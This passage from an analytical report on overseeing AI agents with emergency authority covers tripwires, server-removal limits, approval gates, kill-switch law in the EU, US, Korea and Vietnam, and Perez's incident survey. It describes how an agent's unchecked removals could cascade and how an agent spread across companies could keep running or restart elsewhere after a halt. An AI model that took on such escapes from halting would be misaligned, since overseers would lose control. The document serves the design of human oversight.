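| Stop when an action brings no improvement | Engineer on call | The agent makes no more changes of that kind | A slow but correct repair stops early | Fits the AWS failures best; untested on agents |
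| Second independent sensor | Someone who can inspect the equipment or reserves | Only reversible actions continue | A broken sensor delays a necessary action | Would have prevented many USDe liquidations; weak against hidden losses |
| Separate decision to loosen a limit | Someone outside the repair team | The old limit stays | A harmful limit lasts longer | Reasonable, but Proposal 1164 never took effect, so the evidence is indirect |
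| Safe state while waiting | Operator of the equipment | The state holds, with reduced service | Customers lose some service | Necessary, but the wrong state did harm in Iberia and at IRON |
| Named person with power to halt | That person, then a deputy | The deputy takes over and the safe state holds | An unnecessary outage | Useful in failures that last hours; too slow for Iberia |

### A pool of a hundred servers

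Suppose a hundred servers share traffic evenly, and each runs at 70% of capacity. A server fails its health check when its load exceeds 90%, and an agent has authority to remove servers that fail. With n servers removed, each remaining server runs at 7,000 ÷ (100 − n) percent of capacity.

| Servers removed | Load on the rest |
|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% |
| 10 | 77.8% |
| 20 | 87.5% |
| 22 | 89.7% |
| 23 | 90.9% |
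| 25 | 93.3% |

The pool can lose 22 servers. After it loses a 23rd, working servers start to fail the check only because they are busy. If the agent removes them too, the remaining servers get busier and also fail, until the agent has removed them all.

A limit of 22 would be too high, because servers can also fail while the agent is working. If the largest likely fault is the loss of a 12-server rack, the agent can safely remove 22 − 12 = 10 servers. If the rack fails after that, the remaining 78 servers run at 89.7% and still pass the check.

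The limit also has to tighten as traffic grows. If traffic grows by 10%, a full pool runs at 77% and can lose only 14 servers, so the agent's limit falls from ten to two. With the old limit of ten, a rack failure would push the load to 98.7%. Terra's voters instead loosened their limit as trading grew.

The removal limit must apply to the whole pool as well as to each agent. If two agents can each remove ten servers, together they can remove twenty, and a rack failure would then overload the remaining 68.

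The agent should remove servers in batches of five and wait for a new load reading after each batch. If readings are 30 seconds old and it removes one server a second, it could take out ten before seeing the effect of the first. A handover rule based on these numbers could work as follows:

1. After removing five servers, the agent alerts the engineer on call, who then has time to look at the problem before the agent reaches its limit.
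2. After each batch, the agent checks whether customers are getting fewer errors. If they are not, it stops and hands over.
3. If servers that fail the health check are still answering customers' requests correctly, it stops and hands over.
4. At ten removals, or the lower limit for heavy traffic, it stops and hands over in any case.

If nobody answers, the agent removes no more servers. At 77.8% load the pool can keep running, so waiting is safe. If a rack fails in the meantime, the agent can hold the load at 85% by turning away about 5% of requests, which it can reverse as soon as capacity returns.

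The limit does harm if more than ten servers are really broken. If 15 are broken, the agent could safely remove them all, with the load at 82.4%, but it stops at ten and leaves five broken servers among the remaining 90. About 5.6% of requests then fail until the engineer approves further removals. If approval takes 20 minutes, the harm equals about 1.1 minutes of complete outage. The limit is therefore worth having if it prevents at least one hour-long outage for every 54 times it needlessly stops the agent.

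Real servers don't share work perfectly evenly, so some would pass 90% before the 23rd removal, and an operator would need a larger margin. The calculation also covers only failures due to load. If a bad software update is breaking the servers, the second condition is more likely to catch the problem than the limit is.

### The objection that people are too slow

Some crises end before a person can read the alert. The Iberian cascade took 24 seconds, and most of Hyperliquid's forced selling in October 2025 came within half an hour. Waiting can also destroy a system that quick action would have saved, and under the formula that includes a penalty for waiting, acting without asking a person is sometimes the better choice.

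The usual approach is to give agents wide authority over actions they can undo and narrow authority over the rest. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate that first blocks every action on a forbidden list, then approves every action on a low-risk list, and sends all others to a person. Designers sort the actions by whether the agent can undo them and how much damage a mistake would do. Podala Narasimha's version also depends on where the agent is working. In a live system, an agent may read data and propose changes freely, but it needs approval to make most changes and may not delete anything. In a development system, it needs approval only for deletions.

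Sorting actions this way also protects reviewers from approval fatigue, in which users who get too many requests from an agent start to approve them without reading. In March 2020, one person spending a minute on each of MakerDAO's auctions would have needed 74 hours to review them all.

But whether an action is reversible can depend on what has already happened. In the server example, the agent can undo the first removal, but the 23rd can start a cascade that continues even after the agent puts the server back. An operator can reconnect a single solar plant quickly, but Spain needed more than 15 hours to restore its grid. Giving an agent wide authority over reversible actions is therefore safe only if their total effect is limited.

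Authority can also shrink in stages instead of ending at once. In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) propose that crossing a hard threshold should reduce the actions available to the agent. If the problem persists, the agent switches to a cautious policy set in advance, and if the risk stays high, it needs a person's authorization to commit to anything. A specific person is responsible for each escalation. The system keeps working until that person responds, which answers much of the objection. Dai and colleagues also advise setting the thresholds by weighing missed problems against false alarms, delays and the reviewers' workload.

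For events that last seconds, people can only approve the response beforehand. That favors simple automatic rules that engineers can test thoroughly, such as the voltage-based control of reactive power that worked in the simulated Iberia-like grid. An AI agent would add little in those seconds and would be harder to test. It is more useful over the following minutes and hours, when someone must work out what went wrong and there is time to consult a person.

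*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) suggests widening an agent's authority as it proves reliable. This is reasonable for everyday work, but a good record in calm conditions is weak evidence of how an agent will perform in an emergency, as MakerDAO's auctions showed. An operator would learn more from drills that overload a copy of the system, feed the agent outdated readings and leave its calls unanswered.

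### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that a person can interrupt them with a stop button or similar procedure and bring them to a safe state. Article 26 requires organizations that use such a system to suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in electricity supply and critical digital infrastructure, so these rules could cover an agent with emergency authority over a power grid.

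These duties do not apply yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponing many of them took effect on July 27, 2026. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems built into products.

Even then, the Act will leave much of the escalation rule undecided. Perez points out that it does not define a safe state or specify who may order a halt and on what evidence. No public authority can use the stop button. The European Commission can make a company withdraw a general-purpose AI model from the market, but that power is not designed to interrupt a particular agent during an emergency.

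The EU's Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. Firms must also limit how many times a strategy can repeat automatically. When a strategy reaches the limit, the system switches off until a designated staff member turns it back on. This limit combines a tripwire, a safe state and a named person. The kill function suits trading because canceling an unexecuted order is usually safe, though a firm that cancels its buy orders during a crash worsens the shortage of buyers. The kill function cannot reverse completed trades.

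US stablecoin law is instead meant to remove the cause of the death spiral. The GENIUS Act, which became law in July 2025, requires issuers of payment stablecoins to hold at least a dollar of approved reserves for each dollar of coins. Cash, bank deposits and short-term Treasury debt count, but the issuer's own token does not. Neither UST nor IRON could have met this requirement. The Act takes effect no later than January 18, 2027.

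It does not ban every coin backed by its issuer's own token, but it orders the Treasury to study coins that rely solely on another token from the same creator. IRON would not fit that description, because USDC backed three quarters of it. The reserve requirement also leaves other feedback loops in place, since USDC lost its peg in March 2023 despite its reserves.

Perez argues that US law does not give anyone the power to halt a running AI agent. Of the forty laws, standards and company policies Perez surveyed, only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything, and three of those apply to a system in operation: the EU's AI Act, a Korean law and a Vietnamese one. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people. Vietnamese authorities can require a suspension after a serious incident. In the United States, the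 AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown, but Congress has not passed it.

Legal authority would not be enough to stop an agent whose parts belong to different companies. One company may run the model, another the program that carries out the model's instructions, and a third the servers. If the first company stops the model, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received. If the third shuts down a server, the program can restart elsewhere.

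Perez's own data also suggest that the technology to stop agents, rather than the legal authority, is often missing. Perez used two language models to classify reports of 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI and found that nobody stopped the system in 972 of them. In 632 of those, a stop was possible in principle, but either the legal authority or the technology for it was missing. Authority was missing in 506 cases overall, but among highly autonomous systems, technology was missing in 30 cases out of 35. Most of those 30 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, and Perez warns that autonomy was among the least reliable classifications. The numbers still support requiring operators to build and rehearse a way to halt their agents before an official is given the power to order it.

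An emergency order could also do damage if the agent is keeping something essential running. A California bill, S.B. 1047, would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Perez proposes that each order give its reasons, expire after a short time unless the agency renews it, and set the conditions for restarting the system.
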